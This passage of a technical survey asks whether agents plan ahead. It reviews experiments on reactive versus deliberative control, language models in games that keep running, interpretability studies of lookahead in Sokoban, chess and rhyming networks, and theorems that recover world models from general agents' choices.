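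Pollack presents this as a replication of the earlier work. It confirms that commitment can help, but not that cautious agents do better when the world changes quickly. This may be because Pollack's strategy, called *filtering*, ignores new options that conflict with the current plan unless they look important enough to trigger an override. The override makes a committed agent more like Kinny and Georgeff's event-driven agent than their bold one.

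### Robot soccer

By 1993, Michael Sahota had tested the same question on real machines. *Reactive Deliberation* describes two radio-controlled cars, each 22 centimetres long, that played one-on-one soccer at up to a metre per second on a field about the size of a large table. A shared vision system tracked the cars and the ball.

Sahota compared three controllers. The full controller constantly considered alternatives and could interrupt an action. The second, nicknamed "half-wit", used the same code but considered alternatives only when an action had finished or run out of time. The third, "no-wit", switched between attack and defence on a timer. In ten-minute games, the full controller beat half-wit 7–4 and no-wit 11–1, and half-wit beat no-wit 6–3.

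Only the 7–4 result bears directly on Sahota's claim that a robot has to reconsider as often as its environment changes, and it is weak evidence. If each goal had been a coin toss, the full controller would still have scored at least 7 of the 11 about 27% of the time. When no-wit played against itself, the score was 8–2, an even wider margin. Sahota also designed, tuned and tested all the controllers, and acknowledges that a more independent test would be better.

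The cars are a good example of prediction in the fast part of a controller. To reach the ball, a car used one model to predict where the ball would be and drove there. Another model predicted the car's own movements. Half-wit used the same program fragments, so both controllers could predict. The better one differed in how often it compared actions.

### Language models in games that don't wait

A large language model produces text in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, which can take thousands of tokens. In most tests, the world does not change while the model does this.

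In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the agent decides what to do. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic; in Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear; and in Overcooked, it cooks with a partner who acts independently. Each game advances one step in the time the model takes to generate a set number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready, it continues in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

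The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then produced a series of actions. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which had to answer within every step. A score of 1 is the best that any agent achieved. At medium difficulty, the results were:

| Agent | Tokens per step | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
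| Planning | 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Planning | 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Planning | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reactive | Any of these | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The planning agent fell behind as the tokens per step dropped from 32,000 to 16,000 in Snake, and from 16,000 to 8,000 in the other games. It often failed by carrying out an outdated plan, for example by turning a snake that had moved while the model was generating the plan.

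Wen and colleagues also ran the two models in parallel and gave the fast one the slow one's unfinished reasoning. At 4,000 tokens per step, this combination, AgileThinker, averaged 0.58 over the three games, against 0.39 for the reactive agent and 0.05 for the planning agent. In Snake at that speed, however, the reactive agent scored higher than AgileThinker, 0.48 to 0.42. AgileThinker kept most of its advantage when the two models had to share the computing power of one, so the advantage didn't come only from more computation.

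DeepSeek-V3 was "reactive" only in a weak sense, because it could still write thousands of tokens before each move, easily enough to work out where a car would be next. The experiment therefore compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The pace was also extremely slow for a game, with each step lasting six minutes in a test timed by the clock.

In one variant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program to play the game instead of listing moves itself. For Freeway, its slow reasoning produced a fast program that searched through possible sequences of moves. The program scored 0.70 at 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 0.23 for ordinary planning. The approach did badly in Snake, where the programs looked only a few moves ahead.

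### Better play through earlier thinking

Newer models still have this problem. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, including Mario and Tetris, with the game either paused or running while the model responded. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a much faster model called Jev in five of the six when the games paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

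Pan and colleagues then ran GPT-6.1-sol between games. It analyzed Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions and wrote rules for Jev to follow, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev tried out draft rules, and the researchers adopted a new set only if it raised scores on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.19 without help during play.

Like Schoppers's planner, GPT-6.1-sol finished its lookahead before the action started and stored the results as rules. The rules needed testing. After one round, rules written only from records of Jev's failures left Jev's average at 13.08, while rules that both models had practised with raised it to 19.35.

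### Learning when to think

An agent can also learn how long to think. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. They started with slow games and gradually sped them up. They also gave the model each new view of the game as it reasoned, so it could revise its choice of move before acting.

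The researchers separated failures caused by a bad move from failures caused by being too late. The following results are for a Frogger task that was not part of the training, with only 50 tokens per step:

| Training | Failed by being too late | Failed by a bad move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that wait | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A forced answer at every step | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Games that keep running, with a free choice of when to act | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

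The model that chose when to act also matched or beat a version trained to act without reasoning, at every speed tested. This is consistent with the crossing curves that Wen and colleagues found, because the earlier planning agent always finished its reasoning before acting, whereas an agent that can cut its thinking short can respond quickly whenever a delay would do too much harm. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games, and their training method requires the trainer to control the speed of the world.

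Constant planning can be a mistake even when time costs nothing. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, argue that an agent should make a new plan only if

V(new plan) − V(old plan) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The left side is the expected gain in future reward. The drawbacks on the right are computation, delay, and the instability caused by changing plans too often. Tileworld was mainly about delay. Paglieri and colleagues used games that pause until the agent acts, so the delay term is zero.

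Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model, was told to plan at various fixed intervals in two tasks: playing the survival game Crafter and finding a path through a partly hidden network. It did best in both when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network task, it backtracked most when it planned at every step, which supports the idea that unstable plans are harmful in themselves.

Telling models to plan "only when necessary" didn't work reliably, so the researchers trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, then trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for plan length. It reached a reward of 0.387, against 0.379 for the untrained large model, and generated 85% fewer tokens. The scores are nearly equal, and only the small model had trained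 on the game, so the reduction in computation is the more interesting result.

When the researchers raised the penalty, the model wrote fewer plans but played almost as well. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to plan implicitly, in its weights. It may instead have learned good responses to familiar situations and stopped needing plans. As with the robots that stopped generating video, it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

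## Neural networks that learned to look ahead without being built to

Game scores couldn't show whether Paglieri and colleagues' trained model had stopped planning or had begun to plan inside its network. For a few networks, researchers have answered this sort of question by reading and changing the numbers inside them. The best-studied of these networks plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 four-box puzzles to see whether it would learn to plan without a built-in planner.

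### A network trained only by reward

The network takes in a picture of the grid and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of future reward. It has three main layers and runs them three times before every move, so each choice takes nine layers of computation in sequence. The layers also keep a memory between moves, laid out like the grid, with a set of numbers for each square. Each pass updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it.

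The network earned 10 points for solving a puzzle and 1 for getting a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. Training was model-free and included no world model, search routine or solutions to copy.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty. An agent that used an explicit model of the game to simulate 15 steps ahead solved 84%. However, the network's grid layout suited the puzzle, and a network with similar memory units but no grid solved only 74%.

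Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. To test whether extra time helped, they blocked the network's first few moves, so that it received the same picture of the puzzle up to ten times and could keep computing. This raised its success on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%.

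For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, which solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty puzzles by the end of training. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16. The extra steps helped most on puzzles with long solutions. In puzzles the network could solve only with extra thinking time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

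These results show that the network doesn't finish all its useful work when it first receives the puzzle. The extra work isn't necessarily prediction, because information about distant walls might need several passes to spread across the grid.

### Reading a plan out of the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a network of the same design. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions.

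Bush and colleagues read the network's memory with very simple classifiers called *linear probes*. For each square, a probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer stores there and computes five weighted sums, one each for up, down, left, right and never. The option with the largest sum is the probe's prediction. One probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 others.

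The probes did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the grid. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle by itself, and its success would show nothing about the network. A probe with 160 adjustable numbers and input from only one square can't do that.

When Bush and colleagues drew the answers on the grid as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network computed, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle, the network first formed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows matched its later moves better and better over the 15 extra passes.

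A stored response to the picture cannot easily explain this, since the picture stayed the same while the plan improved. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the network changes its plan when walls appear or disappear during a puzzle, although walls never changed in training. These are informal revaluation tests, but they are selected examples rather than a measured success rate.

### Changing the plan

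A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To exclude this, Bush and colleagues changed the memory and observed what the agent did. If g is the list of numbers stored at a square and w is the probe's list of weights for "up", the probe's score for "up" is w · g, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. They replaced g with g + w, which changes the score to

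w · (g + w) = w · g + |w|²

The score for "up" therefore always rises. If the network uses the same information as the probe, the agent should now behave as if its plan included going up from that square.

The tests used 400 puzzles with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing the last box. The agent normally took the short one. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the network.

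Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard puzzles. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. When they changed the direction the probe read for a box, the agent took the matching action 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% if they counted a success with any direction that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. Changing the direction read by a probe for the agent's own movements worked much less often, only 20.7% of the time even by the second measure, so the plan seems to consist mostly of where the boxes will go. When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

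### How the network builds a route

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the plan forms. The network's three layers each store 32 numbers per square, for a total of 96. A *channel* is one of these 96 numbers taken across all the squares. The study found that 59 of the channels hold the plan. For example, a high number in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing the plan channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing it for 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

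A simplified case shows how the channels work. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 4:

1. The network detects the box and the target in the picture and raises the "right" channel at squares 1 and 3.
2. Fixed connections extend a raised "right" value to the next square along, forward from the box and backward from the target. Square 2 rises, and the route is complete.
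3. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there. The same connections carry it back along the route and erase it.
4. If another route starts from the same square in a different direction, each lowers the other's value, and the stronger one survives.

The connections in step 2 encode the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. This fact is part of a world model, although the network wasn't explicitly trained to form one. The network also infers, by the working definition used so far, because it applies the fact repeatedly to reach a conclusion it hadn't stored.

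Evaluation is harder to find in the network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan but didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by comparing plans. The competition in step 4, however, is a kind of comparison. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active. But the values don't measure a route's quality the way the reward does, because they don't fall as the route gets longer. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target first.

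The researchers used this explanation to predict what a change to the network would do. They had trained the network only on 10-by-10 grids, and long routes faded before they were complete. When the researchers made the extending connections 1.4 times stronger, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 grid.

### Walking in circles to gain time

At the start of a puzzle, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan was worse than usual when it began a circle, and that the plan improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained networks that could also stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced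 much of the circling.

The network therefore learned from reward alone to delay acting until its plan was better, whereas Tileworld's designers had to make that choice for their agents. Some of the circling may be accidental, since a quarter of the early circles remained with the extra time.

### Chess without search

Strong chess programs normally search through millions of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a *transformer*, the type of network that large language models use, to reproduce the estimates. To play, the network estimates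 the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

The result is like a universal plan, because a search program did the lookahead beforehand. But the network can't be a table of positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in its training data. The following ratings come from a tournament among programs, and higher ratings mean stronger play. Leela, another leading chess program, normally combines a network with search.

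| Player | Searches while playing? | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, and they call this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). Online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and nobody has tested such networks at slow time controls. Search still makes newer networks stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a stronger network for Leela, and versions of Leela that combined this network with search outperformed tournament fields that included Stockfish.

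Testing a chess network under changed rules reveals more about what it has learned than a high rating does. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network that plays without search on Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. The network reliably made legal moves in very unfamiliar positions, but it adapted its strategy only partly, and programs that search did better. Against human players, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. It had evidently learned more than a set of familiar positions, but it could not adapt as fully as a planner that can apply any rules it is given.

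### Traces of the next move

A chess network that plays strongly without a search program might just judge the present position well, or it might look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's move-choosing network, which has 15 layers and a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because such puzzles are less likely to have an obvious answer.

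In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on square g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses that move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied the numbers for a single square from that run into a run on the original position.

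Copying the square of White's *next* move had a large effect in the middle layers. It reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across all the puzzles, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

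Jenner and colleagues also found a connection in the twelfth layer that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting it to zero could reduce a 50% probability of the correct first move to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The probe shows that the network contains information about the later move, and the other two tests show that it uses this information to choose the first.

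The opponent's reply had no similar effect, perhaps because it is usually obvious in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, but Cruz (2025) did in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In a set of 609 puzzles, disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but the traces were faint by then, and the effects varied greatly between types of position.

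### When lookahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network can also look ahead and then output a move that doesn't reflect the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, so the lookahead was apparently working. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the correct move higher.

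The later layers favoured safer moves, but the right answer was often a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which White could checkmate at once with the queen, but a newer Leela network preferred a pawn capture. It gave the capture a probability of 35.8% and the checkmate 28.8%. The network processed the candidate moves along largely separate pathways, and the paper traces the error to the weight the network gave to defence.

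Lookahead is only one influence on the move Leela's network chooses, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it, whereas STRIPS would have stopped as soon as it found a plan that reached the goal. More training can shift the balance in Leela's network a little. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network by having it play against itself without search, its accuracy at finding checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Training on puzzles alone improved its tactics most but lowered its rating by about 260 points, so playing well takes more than finding forced wins.

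### Rhymes and the next word

A language model produces text one token at a time, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token, but it might still prepare for words further ahead. Rhyming verse is a good test because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes ahead. The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the second line, and it went on to write a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

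The intended ending existed early and affected the words that came before it, so the model did not choose the rhyme only at the last word.

Finding information about later words inside a model isn't enough to show that it is looking ahead. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguish two ways this information could arise. In *pre-caching*, the model does work now that helps only with later tokens. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that help with the next token also happen to help later. For example, recognising that a sentence is about surgery helps a model predict the next word, and also helps if "scalpel" comes up ten words later.

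Wu, Morris and Levine tested whether language models compute information specifically to help with later tokens (pre-caching) or whether information computed for the current token also happens to be useful later (breadcrumbs). They trained models without any incentive to help later tokens. These models performed much worse on an artificial task that required preparation. On ordinary text, the change in training made little difference to small models, which favours breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size. Breadcrumbs explain the rhyme result less convincingly, because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" does little to help a model choose its first word.

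Later studies of rhyme disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts a model as planning only if it represents the coming rhyme in a way that affects the last word, and the words in between make that ending more likely. It reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds only half of this in the Qwen-3 family. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, strengthening the features for a new rhyme changed both the ending and the words before it. But when a model received those earlier words without the strengthened features, it still produced the original rhyme about 60% of the time, so the words alone had not committed it to the new ending.

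In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families and found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, more clearly in larger models. They then replaced the activity at the line break and found that the ending depended on it in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line when it was needed, since the earlier text was still available to them.

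The results for Qwen may be consistent with each other, because strengthening a feature shows that a model *can* follow such a signal, while replacing its normal activity tests whether it usually does. Ma and Rui's finding is also a good reason not to treat a rhyme as a plan just because it can be read from a model's activity. Like Brooks's robots, most of these models can look up what they need when they need it.

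### Lookahead written out in words

A language model runs through its layers once per token, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. Written reasoning gets around this limit because the model can use what it has already written. For example, a model playing Sokoban through text might write that pushing the box left would trap it in a corner and that pushing it up would leave a clear path to the target, then answer "up". The text contains the predicted results of two actions and a comparison between them, so the lookahead is in the output, even if the network never represented more than a few words ahead while writing it.

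This is still formally a policy, since it maps the text so far to the next token. The Sokoban network's circling is a primitive version of the same thing, since the extra moves give the network more computation. But the circles carry no information, and the plan stays in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, similarly corrects itself partway through its reasoning, though in writing.

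Reading a model's written plan doesn't require a probe, but the plan's presence doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The model might settle on an answer internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. Researchers can test this the same way as for the Sokoban network, by changing the predicted result, here in the text, and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

### Heuristics or planning

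A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still say that the networks have learned heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than planning. Whether the networks plan depends on how planning is defined, and different results meet different definitions.

| Definition of planning | Sokoban network | Leela's network, in selected puzzles | Language models writing couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copes with new cases and does better with more thinking time (Guez and colleagues) | Yes | Copes with new cases, but its computation per move is fixed | Not tested |
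| Stores a sequence of future actions that predicts and causes what it does (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) | Yes | Partly, for its next move and sometimes later ones | Only the ending, and only in some models |
| Forms plans, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on them (Bush and colleagues) | Yes, though the evidence for evaluation is mostly examples | Partly | Not shown |
| Generates several plans and picks the one with the highest value (Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search) | Partly, since routes compete without a proper measure of value | Some evidence of alternative lines | Not shown |

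Ruoss and colleagues tested how their network plays but not how it works internally, so they showed only that it meets the requirement to cope with new cases. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead, since it resembles Leela's network in design and strength.

The Sokoban network uses heuristics, such as preferring straight routes and tending to accept the first one that connects. But STRIPS also used rough scores to guide its search, and it still counts as a planner. The network's rules represent where a box will go, and together they form a route that the network then follows. In Sokoban, the heuristics are therefore how the network plans. The objection that a model uses heuristics instead of planning is much stronger for rhymes, where most of the models that Ma and Rui tested did well enough by looking back at the earlier line.

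*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* classifies learned policies as reactive. That is wrong for at least one learned policy, the Sokoban network, which looks ahead. The network would still fail Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 test for a deliberative agent, because it has no symbols and doesn't reason in logic. A language model that writes out its reasoning comes closer to passing, since it works through explicit statements about the world, and much of what it writes fits their phrase "pseudo-logical reasoning" rather well.

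## What success at many goals proves about an agent's world model

Researchers could show that the Sokoban network plans because they could read and change the numbers inside it. Often an observer knows only the agent's policy. Success at one goal then proves little, since a table of stored actions can match a planner. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who can give a capable agent enough different goals can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. The paper presents this as an answer to Brooks's argument that an agent can use the world as its own model.

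### Goals made of sub-goals

The environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of P for every combination of state, action and next state. This definition matches the predictive sense of the term.

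A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent has to meet now, at the next step, or eventually. A cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal can also allow alternative sequences, such as cleaning two rooms in either order. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes this bound holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. It also assumes the agent never chooses at random, but it makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained.

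### Bets that reveal a probability

Theorem 1 states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101. If δ is 0.5, it is at most 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best one, the error is still at most about 0.07 if n is 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.01, a perfect agent and n = 101, it is 0.014, which is more than P itself, so the agent needn't represent the event as possible.

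The proof uses goals that make the agent place a bet. Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can achieve the goal in either of two ways:

- It turns left now, then presses the button on ten separate visits, and the door opens at most k times.
- It turns right now, then presses the button on ten separate visits, and the door opens more than k times.

The turn has no effect on the button, but it commits the agent to one of the two outcomes.

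| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

An observer who knows nothing about the button can set this goal repeatedly, raising k each time. A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse option whenever it is at least half as likely as the better one, as it is at k = 6 and k = 7. The switch can then come anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, so the estimate ranges from 0.6 to 0.8. A goal with ten presses has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the turn and two for each press.

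Richens and colleagues also state that for small δ and large n, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus 1/n. This is consistent with the general bound, which shrinks only as 1/√n even for a perfect agent, because that bound also has to cover agents that switch far from the median. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average. At n = 101 there are 50 presses, so its error is at most 1/50, or 0.02, which is within the bound of 0.07.

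These goals rule out Brooks's strategy by design, because the agent has to turn left or right before it can touch the button. A robot that could try the button twenty times first would not need to store anything about it.

### Agents with narrower aims

Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose switch A turns on a lamp 90% of the time and switch B 20% of the time. An agent that has to light the lamp at the next step will use A. It would do the same if the chances were 51% and 50%, and could use either if they were equal. Even a perfect policy for such goals therefore doesn't narrow down any single probability, and the agent doesn't need a world model.

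An observer who assumes that the two switches aren't exactly equal can still learn from the policy that A is better. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an observer learns from the best policy for a single goal, expressed as a reward for being in certain states. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment, the policy provides exactly log₂ m bits for each state, where m is the number of actions.

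The actions' names are arbitrary, so swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of possible environments, and learning which policy is best amounts to learning which of m equally likely actions is right in each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full world model would need a probability distribution for each of the 100 pairs of state and action. The policy provides less than half a bit per pair, which is some information but too little to simulate the environment.

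Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in Theorem 1 feel unnatural, unlike maximizing reward, which is the standard goal in reinforcement learning. The objection is fair, but their own result holds only for an exactly optimal policy, while Theorem 1 holds even for agents that fail often.

### Agents that broke the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. This version needs simpler goals but gives weaker guarantees. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering.

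None of the agents met the theorem's conditions. At every amount of training and every goal depth, the agent failed some goals completely, so δ was 1 and the bound was useless. But the method worked well on average. For a goal depth of 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps of experience to 0.034 after 10,000. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n, like the theoretical bound, where n is the greatest goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%.

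For agents with just 500 steps of experience, deeper goals reduced the error slightly, from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. Most of the remaining error was presumably the agents' own, since testing an agent can only reveal what it has learned.

All of these agents were model-based, and the method recovered their world models from their choices alone. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions fail, but the dispute is about agents trained without a model, and the experiment didn't include any such agents.

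### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended Theorem 1 to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. At 0.5, an agent could satisfy the bound by tossing a coin to decide which way to turn, without any information about the button. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't choose at random. An observer can ask such an agent to bet on either r openings in a row or s failures in a row, and vary r and s.

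The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is strange, because such an agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that it can still succeed because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After placing the bet, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have pressed the button often enough, so it only has to work out which outcome is more likely.

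In the proof of Theorem 1, depth provides repeated trials, much as more tosses of a coin give a better estimate of its bias. A goal of depth 101 requires one well-informed bet rather than a plan with 101 steps. This weakens one interpretation of the theorem, in which Richens and colleagues describe deep goals as long-horizon tasks and conclude that agents need accurate models to achieve them. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick.

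The strangeness also comes from defining goals by states the agent can't observe. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, every policy is equally good and none needs a model. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that the environment can return to its starting point, so that an observer can recreate a history and question the agent again. They show that an agent optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a predictive model of its observations.

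### When the world changes

Theorem 1 is about new goals in an unchanged environment. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved a related theorem, which shows that an agent must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it continues to do well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition that an agent can keep control of an outcome while other things change only if it knows what the outcome depends on, what those things depend on in turn, and so on.

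Adapting to a change in how the world works takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose pressing a button makes a light and a buzzer come on together. The light might trigger the buzzer, or the buzzer might trigger the light. An agent that only receives new goals doesn't need to know which, because the button has the same effects either way. But if somebody removes the bulb, the agent can't tell whether the buzzer will still work unless it knows which one triggers the other. Success at new goals is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's knowledge than success after a change in how the world works.

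In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must do well in several environments without being told which one it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, the agent's memory on reaching that state must differ between the two.

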